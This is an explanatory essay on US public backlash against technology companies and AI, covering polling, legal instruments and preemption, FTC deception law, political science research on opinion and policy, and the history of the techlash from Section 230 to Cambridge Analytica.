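# Public backlash against technology companies and AI in the United States, and whether it produces binding oversight

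## What counts as a backlash and what counts as binding oversight

Americans have turned against their largest technology companies twice in ten years. The first wave, which journalists called the techlash, began around 2016. As a result, Alphabet (the owner of Google), Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft lost much of their goodwill among the public and in Washington. The second wave has grown since 2023 and is aimed at artificial intelligence systems, the firms that make them, and the data centers where they run.

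Hostility on this scale changes what a company may do only if it leads to binding oversight, meaning a legal duty that an authority or a court can enforce with a penalty or an order. It is hard to judge whether this has happened because news coverage uses "backlash" for both bad polls and lost zoning votes, and "regulation" for both signed pledges and acts of Congress.

### Attitude, salience and mobilization

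"Backlash" covers at least three things, and each needs its own measure. Attitude is what people tell pollsters they think. Salience is how much the issue affects their vote compared with other issues. Mobilization is what they do about it, through means such as protests, ballot measures and boycotts.

UMass Poll's *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026) found that, in a national survey of 1,000 people, 11% supported an AI data center in their own community and 65% opposed one. Even among Republicans, the more supportive party, 52% were opposed and 18% were in favor. The same month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86% of respondents backed independent safety standards for AI companies and 73% were concerned about a possible threat to human survival.

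Salience was much lower in 2026, though it was climbing, and the figures depended heavily on how pollsters asked. An October survey by AP-NORC, a polling partnership of the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research center NORC, let people name several issues as most important to their vote, so they could add AI without dropping another issue. *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that 85% named the economy and 35% named AI. *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026) describes a July Pew Research Center survey that asked voters, without a list, for the one issue they most wanted candidates to discuss. Economic answers made up 29%, and AI fell short of the 4% cutoff for the main results. In September, 16% of Americans named AI as a policy priority, which *Chatbot Curious,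 Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026) notes was more than double the December share but still far below the cost of living and jobs.

Some poll questions that seem to measure an issue's salience only measure which position people prefer. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), 71% preferred candidates who support stricter AI guardrails. A voter with that preference could still choose a less strict candidate over grocery prices.

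The three can move separately for fairly ordinary reasons. Answering a pollster takes little effort, so attitudes can harden without anyone acting on them. Boudreau found that AI's favorability had dropped dramatically even while a majority of people reported using it at least once a day. Salience is relative, so a war or a jump in prices can push AI down voters' list of concerns without changing anyone's mind about it. Voters who do care about AI may also have no obvious party to reward, since Daniller and colleagues found that 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy.

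Mobilization needs few people. A couple of hundred neighbors who expect a data center at the end of their road can fill a council chamber even if hardly anyone nationally names AI as a top issue, because they share a concrete stake and know which meeting to attend. The much larger public that wants safety standards has no comparable meeting where it can show up.

Attitudes can also depend on conditions that a headline figure leaves out. Chalfant (2026), in *Americans open to data centers with guardrails, poll finds*, reported that support for statewide data center moratoriums (temporary bans on building or approving them) softens if companies commit to paying the related electricity costs and reducing local environmental harm, so at least some respondents objected to the terms on which data centers are built.

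### A four-part test for binding oversight

The table compares the instruments that governments and companies use by who is under the duty, what legal source creates it, what happens on a breach, and how easily someone can undo it. The entries describe the usual case; individual laws and orders vary.

| Instrument | Who is under the duty | Legal source | On breach | How it comes undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
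| Federal statute | Companies that fit its terms | Congress's powers under the Constitution | Fines, court orders, sometimes private suits or prosecution | A new act of Congress, or a ruling that it is unconstitutional |
| Agency rule | Companies in the agency's field | A power that Congress gave the agency by statute | Penalties or orders under that statute | A new rulemaking, a court ruling or an act of Congress |
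| Consent order | The one company that settled | The settlement, under the agency's statute | Penalties for violating the order | Expiry, often after 20 years, or a change that the agency or court approves |
| Court judgment | The losing party | The statute or common law behind the suit | Contempt of court, seizure of assets | Appeal, or later modification by the court |
| Export control | Anyone who ships the controlled goods or technology | A statute that lets the executive restrict exports | Fines, prosecution, loss of export rights | A new rule, often without prior public comment |
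| Executive order | Federal agencies and officials | The president's authority over the executive branch | Discipline inside government | The next president's signature |
| Procurement condition | Companies that sell to the government | Contract terms and purchasing rules | Loss of the contract, exclusion from future ones | New purchasing rules or the next contract |
| State law | Companies active in the state | The state's general power to legislate | State penalties, sometimes private suits | Repeal, a court ruling or federal preemption |
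| Local ordinance | Builders and owners in one town or county | Powers that the state grants to local government | Refused permits, fines, stop-work orders | A council vote or a state override |
| Voluntary commitment | Nobody, in law | The company's own word | Bad publicity | The company's change of mind |

Voluntary commitments don't count as binding oversight because they impose no legal duty. Executive orders generally don't count either, because they bind federal agencies rather than companies. The exception is an order that uses a power Congress has given the president by statute, such as sanctions. Such an order can bind companies, but its binding force comes from the statute. Procurement conditions only partly qualify, since a court will enforce the contract but a company can avoid the duty by not selling to the government.

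The remaining seven are binding, but they differ considerably in scope and durability. A town can block construction within its limits but cannot control what a company trains elsewhere. Export controls carry severe penalties, but an administration can rewrite them within weeks.

The test deliberately ignores how strict a measure is and how much leverage the government has. A statute that only requires a company to publish a safety document counts as binding, while a detailed pledge to stop building dangerous systems does not. A nominally voluntary government review is also not binding, even if a company finds it impossible to refuse, because no court can fine the company for refusing. Critics call such reviews de facto licensing.

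### The gates a federal bill must pass

A federal statute is the most durable instrument and the hardest to obtain. After a member introduces a bill, it goes to a committee, whose chair largely decides whether it gets a hearing and a vote. Most bills die there, without any member having to vote against them. A bill that survives needs floor time, which the majority's leaders ration, and salience matters at this stage. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), a spring survey of senior congressional staff, asked which three issues would matter most to voters in the midterms. Inflation and the cost of living came up in 93% of answers, and AI or data centers in 6%. Staff who don't expect AI to be a top issue for voters have little reason to press for floor time for an AI bill.

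A bill then needs only a simple majority in the House. In the Senate, ending debate on most legislation takes 60 of 100 votes. Under the modern filibuster, a minority can block a bill by withholding those votes, without having to keep talking. Democrats will hold 56 seats from January 2027 (Greene, 2026, *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster After Retaking the Senate?*), so even a united party would need four Republican votes. A simple majority can confirm nominees and pass budget measures, but Senate rules bar provisions from budget bills if their effect on the budget is merely incidental, which would probably exclude a duty to test AI systems. A majority could also change the 60-vote threshold, but Senate Democrats disagree about whether to do so.

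Both chambers must pass the same text, and the president must sign it. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators when all are voting. A bill's opponents have to win at only one of these points. Because of the override threshold, Independent Voter News' *Will Democrats End the Senate Filibuster?* (2026) argues that even the most sweeping filibuster reform might change little before 2029, when President Trump's term ends.

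### Preemption

With Congress this hard to move, much of the pressure for AI rules has gone to the states. Whether a state's rules survive depends on preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. Preemption rests on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, under which federal law overrides conflicting state law. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023), a legal primer for members of Congress, distinguishes express preemption, where a federal statute or regulation explicitly displaces state law, from implied preemption, where courts infer an intent to displace state law from the federal law's structure and purpose.

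Implied preemption comes in several forms, which a short guide from Duke University (2022) lists as field, impossibility and obstacle preemption. Suppose a state orders AI developers to publish their test results:

- If Congress had regulated AI testing so completely that it left no room for the states, the state law would fall even without a direct conflict (field).
- If a federal law forbade publication, no company could obey both laws (impossibility).
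- If a federal law promised confidentiality so that companies would share results with the government, a company might manage to obey both, but the state law would defeat the federal purpose (obstacle).

Congress can use a savings clause to keep a federal law from overriding certain kinds of state law. How much state law the clause preserves depends on its exact words, which is why lobbyists fight over the wording.

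An executive order cannot preempt state law by itself. Bullock (2025), in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, explains that an order announces policy and directs federal officials but is not a law that Congress enacted. Preemption has to come from a statute or from an agency rule with the force of law, and Mondaq's *Executive Order on AI Policy Sets Up Likely Litigations* adds that Congress must clearly have delegated the power to make such a rule. A president therefore cannot use just any agency to preempt state law. When the White House asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models, Tech Policy Press' *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI* objected that the commission's authority covers only certain communications providers.

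A president can use an executive order to put pressure on states. Officials can sue states, draft a bill for Congress or look for federal grants to withhold. Bullock thinks the threat to grants is the most likely of these to influence state legislatures, especially in states that need the money, although it would not invalidate any state law.

Preemption can also reduce oversight without replacing it. If Congress barred states from enforcing AI laws for some years and enacted nothing else, the moratorium would be a binding federal statute, but it would bind the states and leave companies with fewer duties than before.

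### When a broken promise becomes deception

The voluntary commitment did worst in the table, but a promise can have legal consequences under Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which outlaws unfair or deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal agency for consumer protection and competition, enforces it. The FTC (1983) set out its test for deception in a policy statement that still applies. To be deceptive, a statement, omission or practice must be likely to mislead a consumer who is acting reasonably in the circumstances. It must also be material, meaning likely to affect what the consumer buys or does.

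Marlow, an invented company, sells an AI tutor to parents. At a government ceremony, its chief executive signs a pledge to test every model before release. A year later, Marlow announces that it will stop because testing takes too long. No statute required the tests, no customer contract mentions them, and Marlow has been open about the change, so the pledge has no legal force. Section 5 of the FTC Act would be hard to apply even if Marlow had stopped testing without saying so, because the FTC's power covers only commercial speech, a limit the FTC (2016) repeated in a later statement on advertising. Marlow's lawyers would argue that a pledge to politicians is not commercial speech, and they might win.

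Marlow's website calls the tutor "the friendliest teacher in the universe". That is puffery, an exaggeration that ordinary buyers do not take seriously, and the FTC generally leaves it alone. "We believe our tutor is safe" is an opinion, which becomes actionable if Marlow does not honestly believe it or if parents would reasonably take it as a statement of fact.

Then Marlow changes its sales page to "Independent experts safety-test every version before your child uses it" and ships a version that no one has tested. Now each element is in place. The claim is false. The FTC judges reasonableness from the standpoint of the audience, here parents choosing a product for a child. The agency presumes materiality for express claims and for claims that significantly involve safety, so that element needs little argument. A disclaimer in small print would probably not rescue the company. The FTC can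 also act before a child is harmed. Fair (2019), in an outline of the agency's enforcement law, notes that the agency need not prove actual injury and can ask a federal court for an injunction.

Even so, Marlow has not broken any duty to test. Its offense is that what it told parents did not match what it did, and it could fix that by deleting the sentence or by keeping it and running a weak test. Deception law therefore gives a cautious company some reason to promise less or to promise vaguely.

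If Marlow settles, its advertising claims can become an enforceable duty. A first violation of Section 5 usually brings an order and no fine, but a consent order can require Marlow to carry out the tests it advertised and let outsiders check them, perhaps for 20 years, with penalties for each violation. The order would not bind Marlow's competitors. Parents cannot bring a case under Section 5 themselves, because it gives private citizens no right to sue. They depend on the FTC, or on a state attorney general acting under the state's own consumer law.

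## Research on when public opinion changes policy

The FTC decides whether to bring a case like the one against Marlow, and Congress decides whether to make a company's promise law. Political scientists disagree about how much public opinion influences these decisions and what has to happen before a government acts on what people tell pollsters.

### Attention, demand and quiet politics

The economist Anthony Downs argued in 1972 that public attention to a problem moves through a cycle. At first only specialists worry. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, which assumes for a while that someone can fix the problem quickly. Interest fades as people learn what a fix would require and realize that many of them benefit from the arrangement that causes the problem. But agencies and programs created during the alarm usually outlast it. For technology companies, this would mean that most of the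 risk of new regulation falls in a short period, and that a company that can delay a bill past the peak of public attention will probably avoid it.

In Christopher Wlezien's thermostat model (1995), voters compare the level of policy they want with the level they perceive, and polls measure how much more or less they want. When the government does more, demand for further action falls, even if voters' preferred level has not changed. Wlezien found that American demand for more defense spending fell after defense budgets grew. If opinion on AI follows the same pattern, support for more regulation should fall after binding rules pass and rise after a repeal. But voters can respond only to what they notice, so a signed pledge or an executive order might lower demand about as much as a statute would, if people believe the government has dealt with the problem.

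Thomas Birkland's work on focusing events examines how problems first reach the political agenda. Culpepper, Lee and Shandler (2026), in *In the Metaverse, Politicians Can Hear You Scream*, quote his strict criteria. The event must be sudden, fairly rare and harmful (or a sign of greater harm to come). The harm must be concentrated in a particular area or community, and policymakers must learn of the event at the same time as the public. An oil spill meets these criteria, but many technology harms don't, because they build up slowly across millions of users and company staff often know first. Culpepper and colleagues therefore relax the requirements about concentrated harm and simultaneous discovery, which lets them count corporate scandals as focusing events but also makes the theory easier to satisfy. They define a scandal partly by its intensive media coverage, whereas an oil spill can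 be identified without any coverage.

Pepper Culpepper's earlier book *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) examines the rules on corporate takeovers in Europe and Japan and argues that organized business usually wins when voters pay little attention to an issue. Few voters follow takeover rules, so politicians gain little by mastering them and rely on lobbyists and industry experts. Business loses some of this advantage when voters start to care, because politicians who side with it can then lose votes. On this account, even very broad support for AI safety standards would achieve little while voters pay the issue little attention.

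### Whose preferences Washington follows

*Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014) provides the best-known evidence that average citizens have little influence on policy. Gilens and Page took 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked whether people favored a specific change in federal policy, and checked whether the change happened within four years. For each question, they estimated support among people with a median income and among people at the 90th percentile, who earned about $146,000 a year in 2012 dollars. They also recorded how many powerful interest groups supported and opposed each change.

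Each of these three measures predicted policy when tested alone, with coefficients of 0.64 for average citizens, 0.81 for the affluent and 0.59 for interest groups (all measures scaled from 0 to 1). When Gilens and Page put all three into one model, the coefficient for average citizens fell to 0.03, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, while those for the affluent and interest groups fell only to 0.76 and 0.56. A change that one in five affluent Americans supported had about an 18% chance of adoption, and one that four in five supported had a 45% chance. The chance stayed near 30% no matter how many average citizens supported a change. Business groups as a whole had nearly twice the influence of mass-membership groups, mainly because about twice as many of them took part in each issue, since individual groups of each type were about equally influential.

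Gilens and Page also found, without relying on their model, that even when 80% of the public wanted a policy change, it happened only about 43% of the time. They attribute this partly to the hurdles that any federal bill faces.

Critics have mostly attacked the comparison between income groups. *When Do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, 2017) reexamined how often the rich and the middle class want different policies. A conference draft of the paper reported that the two groups agreed on more than 90% of policies and that the rich won 53% of the remaining disputes. *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (Enns, 2015) argued that even when the groups' levels of support differ, following either group can produce the same policy. Suppose 80% of middle-income voters back one bill and 40% back another, compared with 65% and 25% of affluent voters. The gap is 15 points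 on both bills, but a Congress that passes only the more popular one will pass the same bill whichever group it follows.

Gilens, in *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"*, answered that the affluent were twice as likely to get policies they strongly favored. Enns (2015), in *Reconsidering the Middle*, pointed out that this result came from 5.1% of the data. Giving middle-income people the same success rate there would have changed only about 20 outcomes between 1981 and 2004. Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, blames the original finding on Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in one grouping of the data disappears or reverses in another, and traces the problem to analyzing only policies on which income groups differ.

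Enns, and Branham and colleagues, make a good case that "the rich rule" overstates what these data can show. For AI, though, the dispute over income may matter little. If affluent and middle-income Americans both want safety standards, their main opponents are companies, so the estimate for organized groups is more relevant. That estimate could be too low, because the data cover only questions that pollsters thought worth asking and omit the obscure decisions on which business should have the most influence. But the full model explains only about 7% of the variation in outcomes, and scandals, party strategy and luck could account for much of the rest.

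### Users as a shield

Large technology companies may have a further advantage that banks and oil companies lack. In *Are We All Amazon Primed?*, Culpepper and Thelen (2019) call it platform power and attribute it to companies that control how large numbers of consumers get goods, services and information. According to a summary by Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, consumers come to rely on the convenience of these services, so policymakers defer to the companies, even those that are not monopolies. A politician who restricts a service risks angering its users. Good Authority's interview with Thelen, *Uber wants to limit its drivers’ rights in California*, gives the example of Google, which used its own services to lobby Australians against laws that would make it pay for news.

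AI companies seem to have at least some of this protection, since many people use AI daily while disliking it, and a person who distrusts a company can still object to losing its chatbot. But the protection covers the service more than the company. Nobody loses access to a chatbot when a county rejects a data center, so platform power gives a developer little help in getting one approved. Platform power should also be weak against a duty to test models before release, which most users would never notice. But quiet politics would favor companies on testing rules, because lobbyists face little risk in weakening a rule that users never notice.

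### Experiments on corporate scandals

If business is protected when the public pays little attention to an issue, a scandal might remove that protection. Culpepper, Jung and Lee (2024), in *Banklash*, note that the House's Republican majority opposed a corporate governance law weeks before Congress passed it in 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. To test whether coverage of scandals changes voters' views, they surveyed 27,673 people in six countries, then surveyed about 17,500 of them again. In the second survey, some people read an article about a real bank scandal (Wells Fargo's in the American version), while a control group read about an ordinary retailer. The scandal articles raised support for bank regulation by 0.10 to 0.13 points on a five-point scale, or 13% to 17% of a standard deviation. In Britain and Switzerland taken separately, the effect was too small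 to distinguish from zero.

A 2026 study by Culpepper and colleagues tested how reading about a technology scandal affected the opinions of 3,986 people in France, Germany, Britain and the United States. The article they used was about Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that gained access to data on as many as 87 million Facebook users. Among Americans, it raised support for regulating technology companies by 0.32 points on a five-point scale, about three times the effect in Britain, and raised the personal importance of the issue by 0.55 points. People on the right moved about as much as people on the left. Among centrists and conservatives who read the article, the share who strongly supported regulation rose from 36% to 50%, although that comparison does not subtract any change in the control group.

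These effects are respectable for a single article, and the rise in salience matters more because attitudes were already favorable. But participants in both experiments received an article and answered questions immediately afterwards. Outside a survey, many people would never read it, and those who did might forget it within a week. Culpepper and colleagues attribute more than 99% of the Facebook effect to anger, but they randomized only the article, so something else in the text could have produced both the anger and the change of opinion. For example, the article also mentioned that Facebook had escaped legal liability, and some readers may have been reacting to that.

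The lack of a party divide may not hold for every company either. In *Media effects revisited*, Culpepper, Lee and Shandler tracked opinion after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt. Among people who had seen news of the collapse, only Democrats became more supportive of crypto regulation in two rounds of observational data, while only Republicans did in the experiment. The researchers expect partisan reactions to scandals involving politically active chief executives, and the AI industry has several.

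To change policy, a scandal probably also needs a bill that is ready to pass. In a review of Culpepper and Lee's book *Billionaire Backlash*, Prospect recounts how Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance revived the European Union's stalled data protection bill. A European commissioner was already promoting the bill, and only ten members of the European Parliament voted against it the following March.

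### Whether AI opinion follows party lines

A demand that both parties share has a better chance in a Senate that needs 60 votes. Party seems to matter little to whether people support regulating AI in general. *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* (Cobb County Courier, 2025) reports that majorities of both parties favored strict regulation and that party had no significant effect after controlling for demographics and ideology. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a seven-country study with 14,239 observations, found that left-right ideology was at most weakly related to support.

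The agreement is weaker on what a law should do. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) surveyed 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022. About 65% wanted to start regulating AI right away, with no significant difference between the parties. But 67% of Democrats preferred formal government regulation to softer forms of oversight, compared with 38% of Republicans. The bills the paper traces followed the same pattern. Idaho's legislature unanimously required public access to the workings of pretrial risk-assessment tools, after the sponsor dropped a requirement to show that the tools were free from bias. In 2019, Illinois passed a notice-and-consent rule for AI analysis of job interviews with bipartisan support, but some Republicans opposed a 2021 amendment that made employers report applicants' race.

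Only about 2% of the legislators contacted took part in the survey, which predates ChatGPT. The case studies cover only bills that passed, so they don't show how many others failed because of party conflict. Still, they suggest that bipartisan support is easiest to get for bills that impose weak duties.

Partisan conflict over AI may be more likely to come from beliefs about who gains and loses from it than from differences in how much each party uses it. For *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, Sophie Borwein and colleagues surveyed 6,056 Americans and Canadians and grouped them into four categories based on these beliefs. Dolan (2026), in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*, reports that people who saw AI as a threat favored restrictions to protect existing jobs, while optimists favored retraining, and that these beliefs lined up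 with existing political preferences. *The Politics of AI*, published by the National Bureau of Economic Research, found that 30.1% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans used AI frequently in early 2026, but the gap was no longer statistically significant after controlling for education.

Beliefs like these could feed AI populism, which sets ordinary people against an AI elite they see as self-serving. Sun (2026), in *AI populism's warning shots*, expects most people who protest or regulate AI to care less about the technology than about how it affects causes they already support. Politicians may be slow to anticipate this. A Canadian study, *Causal Beliefs about the Economic Effects of AI*, compared 1,100 local politicians with 5,510 constituents and found that politicians most often expected AI to complement workers, while citizens were more likely to expect it to replace them. AI populism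 would draw more public attention to AI, which helps regulation, but it could also tie AI to issues that already divide the parties.

### The claim that alarm brings regulation

Some commentators think the backlash will almost certainly lead to regulation. Brookings' *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* (2025) describes a "common reform cycle" in which problems with a new technology accumulate, the public calls for intervention and policymakers respond. Its examples are cars, television and the internet.

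Governments regulated all three technologies to some degree, so they can't show how often public alarm fails to produce regulation. Alarm over comic books led to Senate hearings in 1954, but Congress passed nothing and publishers adopted a voluntary code. Hearings on violent video games in 1993 led to an industry rating board, and in 2011 the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling such games to minors. The chosen examples also fit only loosely. Television stations needed federal licenses from the start, before there was any public alarm. Federal safety standards for cars came in 1966, more than half a century after the Model T and shortly after General Motors admitted to having investigated its critic Ralph Nader. A scandal seems to have prompted them more than a steady accumulation of problems did.

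The scandal research has a milder version of the same problem, since its leading examples are scandals that produced laws. The Brookings claim also sets no deadline, so continued inaction cannot refute it. By contrast, *The Coming AI Backlash* (McGuire, 2026) makes a testable prediction that AI policy will be the most important issue in the 2028 presidential election.

### Predictions that the record could contradict

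1. If quiet politics is right, technology companies should escape binding duties they oppose in years when few voters care about the issue. A strict law that passed over industry opposition in such a year would count against the theory. So would several years of high salience with no new duties.
2. Scandals should lead to binding rules soon, within perhaps two years, or not at all. The theory is in trouble if the biggest scandals produced nothing, or if the main laws arrived without one.
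3. The thermostat model implies that demand for more regulation rises after a visible repeal and falls after visible new rules. Demand that kept climbing after both would contradict it.
4. Platform power should make it harder to restrict a popular service than to block a data center. It would be wrong, or at least much weaker than Culpepper and Thelen suggest, if lawmakers readily banned services with millions of users while developers won most of their local fights.

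## From Clinton to the first Trump administration, 1993–2020

For most of this period there was no backlash. Americans liked technology companies, presidents of both parties courted them, and the companies' binding duties came mostly from lawyers applying old statutes. In 1996 Congress gave the industry its most valuable legal protection, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. The next year the Clinton administration issued a policy framework for online commerce whose first principle was that the private sector should lead.

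### Section 230 and the first privacy laws

In 1995 a New York court ruled that the online service Prodigy was legally the publisher of a user's message accusing a brokerage of fraud. The court reasoned that Prodigy exercised editorial control by screening posts with software and having "Board Leaders" remove messages that broke its guidelines (Congressional Research Service, 2019). A federal court had earlier cleared CompuServe, a rival that did not review what its users posted. Moderating posts therefore increased a service's legal risk.

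Congress passed Section 230 in 1996 to remove that risk. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* (2024) describes the law's two main protections. Courts may not treat a website as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided, and a website is not liable for removing objectionable material in good faith.

Suppose a diner falsely writes on a review site that a restaurant poisoned three customers. Under Section 230, the restaurant can sue the diner but not the site. The site can leave the review up after the restaurant complains, because it keeps its immunity even if it knows the content is illegal. *The Exceptions to Section 230* (Johnson and Castro, 2021) traces this principle to a 1997 appeals court ruling. The site would lose its immunity if its own staff had written the review or contributed materially to what made it unlawful. Section 230 also does not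 protect sites against federal criminal charges or intellectual property claims.

The most important internet law of the period blocked duties that courts might otherwise have imposed on the companies, and it added none of its own. Two decades later, it came under attack from both parties.

Children's privacy was an exception to this light regulation. The FTC surveyed children's websites in 1998 and found that 89% collected personal information from children, while fewer than one in ten gave parents any control over it. Congress passed the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) the same year. The law requires sites that are aimed at children under 13, or whose operators know a user is under 13, to get a parent's verifiable consent before collecting the child's data, and the FTC can seek fines for violations. In 2019, Google and its subsidiary YouTube paid $170 million to settle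 COPPA charges. But a general-audience site that never asks users' ages, or accepts a false birth date, can often avoid the consent requirement.

Adults got no equivalent protection. The FTC asked Congress for a general online privacy law in 2000, but Timothy Muris, whom George W. Bush made chairman the next year, preferred to enforce existing laws. Public irritation with junk email did produce binding federal rules in the CAN-SPAM Act of 2003, which let companies send commercial messages until the recipient opted out. The act also preempted much of a stricter law that California had already passed, which would have required consent in advance and let recipients sue.

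### The Microsoft case

In May 1998 the Justice Department and about 20 states sued Microsoft under the Sherman Antitrust Act of 1890. They accused the company of illegally protecting the monopoly of its Windows operating system, partly through contracts that discouraged computer makers from promoting the rival browser Netscape. The trial judge ruled against Microsoft in 2000 and ordered its breakup into two companies. A year later an appeals court upheld the finding that Microsoft had illegally maintained its monopoly, but it threw out the breakup and removed the judge from the case, which he had discussed with reporters. The Bush administration dropped the demand for a breakup in September 2001 and settled in November.

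The settlement barred Microsoft from retaliating against computer makers that carried competing software, and required it to share the technical information that rivals needed to make their software work with Windows. A court approved the settlement in 2002 and enforced it until 2011. It counts as real oversight under the four-part test, but it came about without a public backlash. Polls during the trial generally found Microsoft popular.

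That does not fit well with the theory of quiet politics. The likely explanation is that businesses were on both sides. Netscape and other competitors had pressed for the antitrust case against Microsoft, and prosecutors could bring it without a new law from Congress.

### The public on the industry's side

Before the techlash, the largest public mobilization over internet policy defended technology companies. Two copyright bills, the Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA) in the House and the PROTECT IP Act (PIPA) in the Senate, would have let the government seek court orders against foreign piracy sites. Search engines would have had to remove links to those sites, and payment companies to stop processing their payments. Hollywood and the record labels backed the bills, which had sponsors in both parties.

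On January 18, 2012, the English Wikipedia blocked access to its articles for a day to protest the Stop Online Piracy Act and the PROTECT IP Act. Google put a black bar over its logo and gathered about seven million signatures. Several senators withdrew their support within hours. Two days later, the leaders of the effort in each chamber postponed the bills, which were never revived. Platforms were at their most powerful here because they could show users exactly what they stood to lose. But the protest was more than a corporate campaign, since Wikipedia's volunteer editors had chosen the blackout, and the losing side, the entertainment industry, was also wealthy.

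Meanwhile, the FTC was developing privacy settlement orders, the form of oversight that would matter most after the later scandals. In 2010 Google launched Buzz, a social network inside Gmail that exposed some users' most frequent contacts. Privacy advocates complained, the FTC charged Google with deception, and Google settled in 2011. The order required a comprehensive privacy program and outside assessments for 20 years.

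The FTC's order against Facebook followed in 2012. According to *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra* (2019), the agency's eight-count complaint charged, among other things, that Facebook had made private information such as friends lists public without users' approval and had let outside apps reach nearly all of a user's personal data. The order barred Facebook from misrepresenting its privacy practices. It also required the company to get users' express consent before making changes that overrode their privacy settings, and to run a privacy program that an outside assessor would review every two years.

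The orders had some force, but they bound only the two companies that had signed them. Later in 2012, Google paid a $22.5 million penalty for misleading users of Apple's Safari browser about tracking, a sum that Chopra puts at more than five times what Google had gained.

President Obama proposed general privacy rules, announcing a Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights in 2012 and releasing draft legislation in 2015. The draft would have let industries write their own codes of conduct for FTC approval, and it would have preempted many state privacy laws. Consumer groups found it too weak and companies found it too burdensome, and neither chamber voted on it. Few voters were demanding a privacy law, so members of Congress risked little by not acting on it.

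### How the mood turned

Adrian Wooldridge, a columnist for *The Economist*, predicted a "tech-lash" in 2013. The term became common after the 2016 election, which gave Americans a reason to see social media companies as a danger to the country.

The first shock was Russian interference. According to a late 2017 essay reproduced at dotat.at, the Senate intelligence committee demanded that Facebook, Google and Twitter investigate themselves, and the companies admitted that foreign actors had used their platforms to spread misinformation in contested states. Facebook told Congress that as many as 126 million people might have seen posts from one Russian operation. A 2023 study of Twitter users by Gregory Eady and colleagues found no measurable link between exposure to the Russian accounts and voting behavior. The revelations brought company lawyers before Senate committees on live television.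 Senators proposed the Honest Ads Act, which would have extended the disclosure rules for broadcast political ads to the internet. It never became law, and the companies set up voluntary ad archives instead.

The Cambridge Analytica scandal, in March 2018, was about ordinary people's data. It worked as follows:

1. In 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, a researcher at Cambridge University, offered Facebook users a personality quiz through an app. About 270,000 people installed it.
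2. The app collected data from their profiles, such as the pages they had liked, and also collected data about their friends, who had never seen the quiz. The FTC (2019) alleged that Facebook could share friends' data with apps even when those friends had picked the strictest privacy settings, unless they had also opted out on a separate page for apps.
3. The quiz answers showed which likes went with which personality traits. With that pattern, Kogan could estimate the personalities of the friends from their likes alone.
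4. Kogan passed the results to Cambridge Analytica, which wanted them for targeting American voters.

Early reports, such as *Facebook—Even as it Apologizes for Scandal—Funds Campaign* (Rosenhall, 2018), put the number of people affected at 50 million. Business Insider gives a later estimate of up to 87 million, which would mean that each person who installed the app exposed more than 300 others on average.

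Only the last step clearly broke Facebook's rules for developers. The app collected the friends' data through a feature that Facebook provided. Facebook announced in April 2014 that it would close the feature, but the FTC found that Facebook gave existing apps another year, and alleged that some sharing continued until at least June 2018. It is much less certain that the profiles influenced anybody. Britain's data protection regulator reported in 2020 that Cambridge Analytica had mostly used standard methods, and that some of the company's staff had worried that it was overselling them.

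Pew Research Center's *Americans have become much less positive about tech companies' impact* (2019) found that the share of Americans who saw technology companies as having a positive effect on the country fell from 71% in 2015 to 50% in 2019, while the share who saw a negative effect rose from 17% to 33%. In a 2018 Pew survey, 55% said the companies had too much power and influence.

Two polls four years apart can't show how much of the decline was due to Cambridge Analytica rather than other scandals or the election. UPI (2019) notes that the steepest fall was among Republicans, from 72% to 44%. Republicans had less reason than Democrats to resent Russian posts or a consultancy that worked for Trump's campaign, so something else probably contributed to their change in opinion. The Mercatus Center's *Amidst "Techlash," Many Americans Still View Technology Industry in a Positive Light* interprets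 the drop more mildly, as part of a wider loss of trust in institutions, and notes that technology companies still ranked second among those Pew asked about. That wider loss accounts for some of the drop, but probably not all 21 points, since positive views of churches, for example, fell by 7 points between 2017 and 2019.

### Two complaints that did not make one bill

The left complained about economic power and surveillance. In March 2019, Senator Elizabeth Warren proposed breaking up Amazon, Google and Facebook. The Open Markets Institute's *After the FTC Fails to Fix Facebook, Commissioner Chopra’s Powerful Dissent* called for action against a business model that it said depended on "surveillance and manipulation". The right complained mainly that platforms suppressed conservative speech. A 2019 commentary in The Washington Times welcomed the Pew results as deserved and described the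 social media giants as "outed for bias". The suspicion extended beyond the right, as 72% of all adults had told Pew Research Center that social media sites probably censored political views the sites disliked.

The apparent majority for regulation was divided over its aims. During the 2020 campaign, both Donald Trump and Joe Biden called for the repeal of Section 230, but for opposite reasons. The Congressional Research Service sorts the reform bills into those that would have made sites liable for more of what they host, so that they would take down harmful content, and those that would have made them liable for more of what they remove, so that they would leave lawful content up.

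One type of bill would have made it risky for a site to leave up a post with a false claim about voting by mail. Another type, such as Senator Josh Hawley's 2019 proposal to make large platforms prove their political neutrality to the FTC, would have made it risky to remove the same post. A combined bill would have put the site at risk whether it kept or removed the post, and each party would have been voting for the outcome it was trying to prevent. Fully repealing Section 230 would not have settled the matter either, because the First Amendment probably protects many decisions about which posts to carry.

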